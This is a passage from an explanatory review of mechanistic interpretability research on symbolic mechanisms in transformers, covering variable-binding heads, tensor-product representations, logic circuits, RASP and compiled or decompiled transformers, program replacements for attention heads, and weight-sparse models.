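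1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, work at the last word of each complete example. They attend from it to the earlier word that it matches, and their output mostly reflects which variable it fills.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last word of each example and predict which variable comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, attend to the word that fills that variable in the unfinished example and copy it.

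The attention patterns fitted this account and were sharper for the second example than for the first. Symbolic induction heads are different from ordinary induction heads, since their scores correlated at only 0.13. But symbolic induction scores correlated at 0.82 with scores for function-vector heads, which encode what task the model is doing. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same.

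They also removed heads in order of score. For each of the three groups, the probability of the right answer fell quickly to zero. In a control that removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of the model's heads to do as much damage. Yang and colleagues describe the heads as necessary and sufficient, but by "sufficient" they mean that changing the heads' outputs changes the answer in the predicted way. They did not test the heads' faithfulness.

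It is also unclear what the variables represent. In these prompts, A is always the first word of an example and B always the second. A head that signals "B" could equally be signalling "the second word", or it could be signalling an instruction to repeat the second word, which would fit the overlap with function-vector heads. Yang and colleagues suggest that the symbol abstraction heads copy a word's relative position within its example. If so, the mechanism is close to the pointers in the belief stories. It still doesn't depend on which words are used, but it might not carry over to a pattern laid out differently.

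The independence is also only partial. Across prompts, the outputs of the first two groups were most alike when the variable was the same, but also somewhat alike when the word was the same. Yang and colleagues therefore say the model probably implements an approximate version of their three-stage scheme. They suggest that the leftover information about words might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

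### What makes a network develop variables?

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on a similar task to see when variables appear. Each prompt had one complete example and two words of a second. Most of the networks were transformers the size of GPT-2 small. To test for a variable, the researchers averaged the residual stream at the example's third word over many ABA prompts, giving *e*(ABA), and over matched ABB prompts, giving *e*(ABB). On a new ABA prompt, they then changed the stream *z* at that word, in every layer, to

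*z* − *e*(ABA) + *e*(ABB).

The words stayed the same. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the other rule's answer. A high flip rate means that one vector, averaged over many words, is enough to switch the rule for words that were not part of the average.

| What varied in training | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
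| Size of vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words tied to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The networks trained on only 200 prompts failed on new prompts, so their low flip rate is expected. In the last row, at 100 per cent, half of the words appeared only as A during training and half only as B. These networks were almost always right on new prompts that kept to the same division, but their flip rate was near zero. When Li and Webb swapped the two groups of words, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed. They had apparently learned which words play which role, which is enough for any prompt that keeps to the division. Accuracy on new prompts is therefore weak evidence of a variable unless the prompts put familiar words in unfamiliar roles.

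The flip rates in that row are not entirely independent evidence, because Li and Webb measured them on the exchanged prompts, which those networks already got wrong. The results for different vocabulary sizes don't have this problem. With 100 words and two rules, networks reached high accuracy on new prompts while the flip rate was only 5 per cent, and the rate rose much later in training. With 10,000 words, networks handled the exchanged prompts perfectly even when every word had appeared in only one role during training. Perhaps one rule is easier to learn than the roles of 10,000 words. Capacity also mattered. With 50 words, the standard transformer's first solution had a flip rate of zero. A much smaller two-layer transformer took longer to reach high accuracy, but its flip rate was 96 per cent when it did.

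Li and Webb then removed parts of the transformer that seem suited to symbols. The flip rate stayed at 100 per cent when they made queries, keys and values identical, and when they gave each position its own MLP weights. They also trained a plain MLP with no attention, and it reached 100 per cent in all five runs. They got similar results on a binding task like Feng and Steinhardt's. They conclude that diverse data, not architecture, is the main reason that symbolic mechanisms emerge.

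This strengthens the case for symbols in one respect, because it shows that a network can learn a code for a rule that is independent of the words, without anything in its design that favours such a code. It weakens the case in another, because the task needs very little machinery. The network has to detect whether the third word matches the first or the second, and then output the fourth or the fifth. One switch with two settings would be enough, and a flip rate of 100 per cent shows only that such a switch exists and that the words do not affect it. The plain MLP takes in a fixed number of words, each through its own weights, so nothing suggests that it could apply the rule to a longer list or use the switch for anything else. Calling the switch symbolic would therefore mean little more than that it is independent of content.

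The trained transformers developed the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues had found, but not the symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, they stored the two query words in separate subspaces of the residual stream and rotated those subspaces, depending on the rule, so that the right word ended up where the output layer reads. Li and Webb suspect that the other heads develop only with more varied rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies.

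### Substituting roles and fillers

A model can label a word by adding a binding ID to it because each word has its own position in the residual stream. If a model stores a whole sentence at one position, it could use Smolensky's tensor products to keep track of which word fills which role. These multiply each word, or filler, by its role and then add the results. In the earlier example, "cats chase dogs" became a grid whose first row, (2, 1), represented cats as the subject and whose second row, (1, 3), represented dogs as the object.

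Suppose birds is (3, 0). In "cats chase dogs", the second row holds the object, dogs, as (1, 3). Subtracting (1, 3) from that row and adding (3, 0) gives the rows (2, 1) and (3, 0), which represent "cats chase birds". If a network stores sentences this way, the same arithmetic on its activations should make it process "cats chase dogs" as "cats chase birds".

The rows would not be visible in a trained network, which may stretch and rotate the grid. McCoy and colleagues therefore looked for representations of the form

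*W*(Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*,

where *fᵢ* and *rᵢ* are the vectors for a filler and its role, ⊗ is the multiplication that makes a grid, and *W* and *b* transform the result. The researchers choose which fillers and roles to try. Their method then learns vectors that bring the formula as close as possible to the network's own activations. To test the result, they put the formula's output in place of those activations and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

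How well the formula works depends heavily on the choice of roles. For small recurrent networks that reverse a list of letters, it worked at least 99.98 per cent of the time when the roles counted each letter's position from both ends. It did badly when they counted only from the left or when every letter had the same role. Because the formula can fail, its successes are more informative.

The most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. The researchers replaced the activations for the varying part of the prompt at every layer. With roles designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object", accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's. This worked only if each token's activations represented the earlier tokens as well as the token itself.

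The researchers also edited single fillers and roles. Replacing the filler 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 98 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", GPT-OSS responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90 per cent. Editing a word's own activations was usually enough to change the word, but changing its role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the tokens after the word. The model seems to spread information about structure across more tokens than information about words.

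These results could still hold if the model had a separate, unrelated vector for each combination of filler and role. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving some combinations out when they fitted the formula. If the vectors were unrelated, the formula could match the fillers in the unseen combinations to their roles only by chance, and with three fillers it would be right one time in six. It did much better than chance for almost every network. The exceptions were arithmetic in GPT-OSS and a small transformer trained to interleave letters from the two ends of a list. The failure on arithmetic fits the earlier evidence that language models do sums partly by lookup.

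But the network had been trained on these combinations, which were new only to the formula. Other researchers have often found that networks do badly when a familiar word appears in a new role. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might arrange its representations systematically only for the combinations it was trained on. In that case, the systematic structure would be real, but would not give the network the ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected it to bring.

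Success also does not show how the network builds or uses the structure. The formula covers several other proposals for binding in vectors, so it cannot be used to choose between them, and it may include distinctions that the network does not make. McCoy and colleagues take the results to mean that the networks are approximately symbolic. Their most striking evidence comes from the full stops after sentences with varied grammar. They trained a decoder to reconstruct each sentence from GPT-OSS's activations at the full stop, and at the middle layer it succeeded 71 per cent of the time. The same decoder succeeded 96 per cent of the time when given the formula's version of those activations, which it had never seen in training. It had apparently learned to rely on a structure that is only noisily present in the model's own activations. For these sentences, roles based on word order fitted much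 better than roles based on grammar.

### When content gets in the way

An argument's validity does not depend on its subject matter, so logic is a good place to look for rules that ignore content. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) studied how GPT-2 medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore all A are". They counted an answer as correct if C had a higher logit than B.

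The circuit resembles the one for indirect objects. Early heads favour B, because B followed "all A are" the first time. Induction heads detect that B has occurred twice, and head 11.10 suppresses it. Mover heads then move C to the end of the prompt. On random letters, these heads alone restored the model's full performance, and removing them destroyed it. Replacing the letters with numbers, or "all" with "each", made no difference.

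The results changed when the terms were real words. The same heads were still necessary, and they mostly restored performance when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." The circuit alone was not enough when the premises were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Kim and colleagues also replaced only the subject ("men" or A), which should not affect the choice between the other two terms. The average logit difference did not change with letters but fell by 0.66 with words, though the size of the effect varied widely. Kim and colleagues conclude that other heads add knowledge about the world, which contaminates the reasoning.

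The circuit may not be doing logic even when the terms are letters. Suppressing the repeated term also favours C in "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore all A are", although that conclusion doesn't follow. GPT-2 medium reached at least 60 per cent accuracy on only four of the 15 valid argument forms tested, all four without negatives. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four, but on some of the others the model was right less than 10 per cent of the time. As with "drop the repeated name", a short rule describes the answers on a narrow set of prompts, but the mechanism is one tendency correcting another.

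GPT-2 medium is an old and weak model, and the strength of content effects varies across models. On the basic form, Llama-3.2-1B scored 100 per cent with letters, 81 per cent with true premises and 70 per cent with false ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 100, 99 and 90 per cent. It also used suppression, but at a different place in the prompt.

### Do circuits compose?

In a symbolic system, simple operations combine into complex ones. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) looked for this in a transformer with 58 million parameters, trained to perform ten operations on strings of symbols and combinations of those operations. For example, "repeat" writes a string twice, and "echo" writes it once and then repeats its last symbol. The researchers found a circuit for each operation and ran it on the others.

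The circuit for "repeat" copied strings correctly 90 per cent of the time, as we would expect if copying were part of repeating. The results were odder when Mondorf and colleagues combined two circuits by keeping every neuron that was in either.

| Circuit | Accuracy on "echo" | Accuracy on "repeat" | Accuracy on "reverse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 96% |
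| Both together | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The combined circuit gained a skill that neither part had, but almost lost the ability to reverse. Mondorf and colleagues see this as a sign of some modularity, but it is not the kind a program has. Repeating a string and then reversing the result gives the reversed string twice, which is not the output that "echo" requires. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that joining the circuits pushes the activations towards those for another task the network already knows, which seems a better description than composition.

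The clearest case of composition comes from a much simpler network. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "*c* = 1, *b* = 17, *b* + 19", with addition modulo 59. Some problems had two numbers to add, and others had one or two variables. The network carries out the example in these steps:

1. In the first layer, the position holding 17 attends to the *b* before it and records that variable. The final position attends to *b* and 19, the two things to be added.
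2. In the second layer, the final position matches its record of *b* with the one stored at 17, and retrieves 17. It also retrieves 19 directly.
3. The MLP receives the sum of the vectors for 17 and 19, and produces 36.

The MLP uses the same trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues found in their addition network. Its input is nearly the same whether the problem gives a number directly or through a variable, so the same part of the network does the addition in both cases. When the researchers tested this part on its own with every pair of numbers, it was right 99.94 per cent of the time. The whole network solved 99.4 per cent of problems that required adding a pair of numbers it had never added in training, with or without variables.

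The network was also tested on variables in new places, since some had appeared on only one side of the plus sign in training. It eventually got 99.6 per cent of these problems right, but it learned to solve them last, after learning to add and then to look up variables. For thousands of steps after it learned to look up variables, it still failed when *b* was on the side where it had never appeared, because the final position did not attend to *b* strongly enough. At that stage, the network had a working adder and a working lookup, but its access to a variable depended on which variable it was. As in the earlier addition network, only the combinations were new, since all twelve variable names had appeared in training.

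## Replacing parts of a model with programs

If a circuit carries out an algorithm, a program that implements the algorithm should be able to replace the circuit without changing the network's behaviour. This is harder than patching because the program has to produce every value that the rest of the network needs, while patching borrows values from another run of the same network. Nanda and colleagues successfully replaced the neurons in their modular-addition network with polynomials. Others have since tried this approach on whole small transformers and on attention heads in ordinary language models.

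### A language for transformers

Most of this work builds on RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each token. Some operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does. Two others, *select* and *aggregate*, together act as an attention head. *Select* marks which positions each position attends to, and *aggregate* averages the values at those positions, or copies the value if there is only one. RASP has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

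This program reverses a sequence:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the input "hey", it runs as follows:

1. The indices are 0, 1, 2 and the length is 3, so the second sequence is 2, 1, 0.
2. *Select* marks the places where the two sequences match. Position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0.
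3. *Aggregate* copies the selected tokens, which gives "yeh".

The program needs two layers because a first head has to compute the sequence's length. It can average a sequence that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1 divided by the length, or 1/3 here. When Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to reverse sequences, those with two layers averaged 99.9 per cent accuracy and those with one layer 23.1 per cent. In a two-layer network they examined, the second head had exactly the same attention pattern as *flip*, but the first seemed to compute the length differently.

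The RASP program for sorting also needs two layers, but trained networks with one layer did about as well. They seem to have counted how often each symbol occurred, which is enough when there are few symbols, whereas the program can sort an alphabet of any size. A program therefore shows how a transformer could solve a task, but not necessarily how a trained one does.

### Compiled transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler implements each position-wise operation as an MLP and each pair of *select* and *aggregate* as an attention head, and puts each part in a later layer than the parts it depends on. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables. The program that computes the share of "x" tokens, which Conmy and colleagues used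 to test ACDC, needs a residual stream of only 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one marks whether the token is "x", and one holds the answer.

Compiled weights look nothing like trained ones, so Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method. They also tried to make the models more realistic by training a map that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for changing any layer's output. A compressed sorting model was still almost always right, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. The original model had a separate direction for each position a token might move to, while the compressed one apparently used a single number. The compressed model had therefore departed from the program it was compiled from, with little loss of accuracy, even though training penalized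 such departures.

Recovering a program from compiled weights is fairly easy. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network that reproduced the code exactly for more than 30 per cent of test models. More than 70 per cent of the programs it produced did the same thing as the originals. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) compiles a different language, inspired by the rule-based production systems of cognitive science. Transformers can therefore run symbolic programs if someone sets their weights to do so.

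### Transformers trained to be readable

*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) trains a transformer with a restricted architecture, so that the finished network translates directly into code. The residual stream holds separate named variables. Attention heads copy a value or add up values according to a matching rule, and MLPs are lookup tables. Early in training, a head can read a weighted mixture of variables, but training gradually narrows the mixture to a single variable.

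A readable program can still be wrong. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained such networks, with one to four layers, on nine small tasks. One task was to label each number in a list with how often it occurred. A program with a perfect score on its test sample failed on a list of seven 4s. The researchers found the failure with a solver, software that either proves that no input in a stated range breaks a claim or returns one that does. The code showed that the program counted seven correctly but then answered six, because no training example had needed the answer "seven" and the program had no such label. After the researchers added larger counts to the training data, five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 lists of one to seven numbers drawn from six symbols.

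Longer programs were much harder to follow. The program for listing distinct numbers from most to least frequent ran to over 2,000 lines. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it output 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. Without one of the program's counts, 3 would have scored 15.9 for second place and 4 would have scored 15.8. That count correctly found four 4s, but its weights lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so 4 scored higher. Lee and colleagues could explain this error but not how the whole program ranks numbers. Although the code is discrete, the answer still comes from adding up graded evidence, as in GPT-2's greater-than circuit.

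Forcing the network to make discrete choices can also destroy what it has learned. Partway through training on addition, one network got 90.5 per cent of answers right while it could still mix variables, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2 per cent right. *Learning Transformer Programs* also reports that, for many tasks, a person can write a perfect program of the permitted kind that training fails to find.

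The Discrete Transformer, which Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) present in *Weights to Code*, is stricter still. Its stream is a list of single numbers, each head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP usually takes two numbers and returns one. After training, the researchers test whether each head looks back a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent value. They then search for a formula that fits each MLP. For a task that asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the extracted code is full of constants like 3.57 and −0.41, but it simplifies to

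*y* = *x* + *x′* − 2*xx′*,

where *x* and *x′* are the two bits. This is exactly right for all four inputs.

The extracted programs were perfect on the test data for 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The lowest score was 2 per cent, on a physics task. The networks were small, and Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express. They also showed that the architecture helps determine the algorithm. A network trained to output the larger of two numbers normally computed it with an MLP, but one without MLPs learned to attend to the larger number and copy it.

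### From ordinary weights to RASP

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from transformers that had the standard GPT-2 design and were trained normally. The networks had up to four layers, and each learned a single task, such as sorting or copying.

The method first translates the whole network into a version of RASP, with variables for every route through the layers. The translation is exact if the network's rescaling steps can be treated as linear, but it is very long. A four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string became 16,201,616 lines of code. The researchers then removed whatever had little effect on the output and replaced the remaining matrices, where they could, with simple rules such as "the key equals the query". This left three lines, which calculate each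 character's share of the string and use the shares as the logits.

When the task was to copy a string with no repeated tokens, the method produced the induction algorithm that Elhage and colleagues had worked out by hand. One step corresponds to the previous-token head and another to the induction head.

Unlike an ordinary circuit, the program applies to strings of any length. In the copying task, the matching token could be anywhere, so a circuit with a node for each position needs an edge from every possible location, and longer strings need more edges. A circuit that ignores position avoids this problem but does not specify where the head should attend. The program's rule, "attend to the position whose previous token matches the current one", specifies this for every length.

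The evidence that the programs match the networks is limited. The networks were trained on strings of up to 50 tokens, and Huang and colleagues compared them with the programs on strings of up to 150. They counted a program as successful if it agreed with the network at every scored position on at least 90 per cent of inputs, so a successful program may differ from the network on up to 10 per cent of them. They also could not translate some steps into code. The sorting program still contains a small neural network, whose function they worked out from sample inputs.

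The cases where the method found no short program support it, because a method that could fit a short program to anything would have found one there too. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) used a version of RASP to study when transformers trained on short inputs can handle longer ones, and researchers have conjectured that they can when a short program exists for the task. Huang and colleagues found short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network handled longer strings, and for nine of fourteen formal languages. They found none for the six tasks or languages on which the networks failed to generalise.

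### Python programs for attention heads

Large language models learn too much for anyone to expect a short program to describe a whole model. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead produced programs for single attention heads in normally trained models, including GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Meta's Llama-3B. They showed another language model, mostly Claude Sonnet 4, examples of where a head attends and asked it for a Python function that predicts the head's attention weights from the text alone.

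They scored each program by adding up the smaller of the real and predicted attention weights for every pair of tokens, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67 per cent. They then chose the best program in the whole collection for each head. For 95.8 per cent of GPT-2's heads, that program had been written for a different head. Many of the programs simply attend to the first token, and they seem to capture common patterns of attention better than what is particular to one head.

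The researchers replaced attention heads with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing 25 per cent of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average across the three models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so this is a rise in loss of about 0.15. The test used short, simple stories from the same collection the programs were derived from. Each program replaces only the part of a head that determines where it attends, so what the head copies from there still depends on its trained matrices.

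That figure means little without a comparison to simply deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads did more harm than replacing them with programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the effects were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues think most of the heads they replaced first do very little, so a program could take over without doing anything useful. On question-answering tests, programs and deletion gave nearly the same results in GPT-2 until about half of the heads had been replaced. Replacing only 5 to 10 per cent of heads with programs that had the wrong kind of attention pattern raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent. Outperforming those programs is weaker evidence than outperforming deletion, because a head that attends to the wrong place can do more damage than no head at all.

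### A quote-closing circuit that a solver can check

Somani's study of quotation marks shows how badly a replacement test can mislead. The task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark on 1,280 fixed prompts, half of each kind. The model was the size of GPT-2 small and was trained on web text in the ordinary way, but a few components were changed to make proofs easier. These changes, which included removing the rescaling steps after training, raised the loss to 3.21, compared with 3.13 for a standard model.

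A search for the circuit selected two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0. Somani replaced the part of each head that decides where to attend with a short program that uses token identities and positions. The model then made 23 mistakes, so he trained the whole model further to fix them. Two attempts of 10,000 steps failed, but a corrected version reached exact agreement on all 1,280 prompts with little harm to the model's general performance. Exact agreement is the usual standard for a perfect replacement, but removing both programs also changed none of the model's decisions.

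The model already had this way around the programs before further training. Before any program was inserted, removing both heads still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right, because other parts of the model could do the heads' job. Further training only extended this backup to the remaining 24 prompts.

| Version of the model | Right answers with the programs | Right answers with both programs removed |
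|---|---|---|
| Programs inserted, no further training | 1,257 | 1,256 |
| Whole model trained further | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Only the programs' own output matrices trained | 1,280 | 1,256 |

The last row shows Somani's solution. He froze every parameter outside the two heads, so removing the programs also removes everything that training changed. The result without the programs is therefore the same before and after training, and any improvement must come from the programs.

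A model can still answer correctly after a replacement even if the programs contribute nothing. Here the model was already right on 1,256 prompts with the heads removed, so only 24 of the 1,280 successes could show that the programs contributed. Researchers testing a replacement need to measure how the model performs with the part missing, and to keep the rest of the model from learning to bypass the program. Even a network with about 8,000 parameters learned to bypass its programs during ordinary further training, and when Somani penalised this, the mechanism moved to another head.

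The final circuit runs from the embedding to the first MLP, then to the program in head 7.11, then to the logits. Head 9.0 was unnecessary. For the 1,280 prompts, exact arithmetic proves that this circuit always chooses the right mark, that irrelevant changes to the text do not affect its choice, and that each of its three edges is needed. The choice also provably stays the same when every number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01. Removing the program from the isolated circuit leaves 640 right answers, no better than always choosing the same mark. The full model still has the backup, so the proof covers only the rebuilt circuit and does not show that the full model depends on it.

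### Training for sparse weights

Circuits in ordinary models are hard to write down partly because each neuron connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same loss.

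The circuit for closing quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or channel, not a whole head. An early MLP computes two numbers at each token. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines whether the model closes with a double or single mark. Somani's circuit has the same broad form.

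Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough for two. In a simplified version, two open brackets among eight tokens give an average of 0.25, the same as one among four, so the circuit should treat a long nested list like a short flat one. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction and found that the full model did fail on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The algorithm is simple enough to write down but differs from the rule for matching brackets, and knowing it let the researchers predict where the model would break that rule.

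*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models such as Pythia-70m.

At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its predictions worse, and a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of equal ability. Larger models improve the trade-off, but the researchers have not kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading model. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double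 one belonged. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect.

Even a small circuit can differ from the obvious program for it. Somani also wrote programs for circuits derived from these sparse models, but did not insert them into the models. He used a solver to compare each program with a small network trained to imitate the circuit. The bracket program matched on every input in the range he checked. The quotation program agreed with the circuit on all the examples used to choose it, but the solver found that they differed on an exclamation mark followed by a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program closed the quotation with a double mark, as a person would, while the circuit chose a single one.
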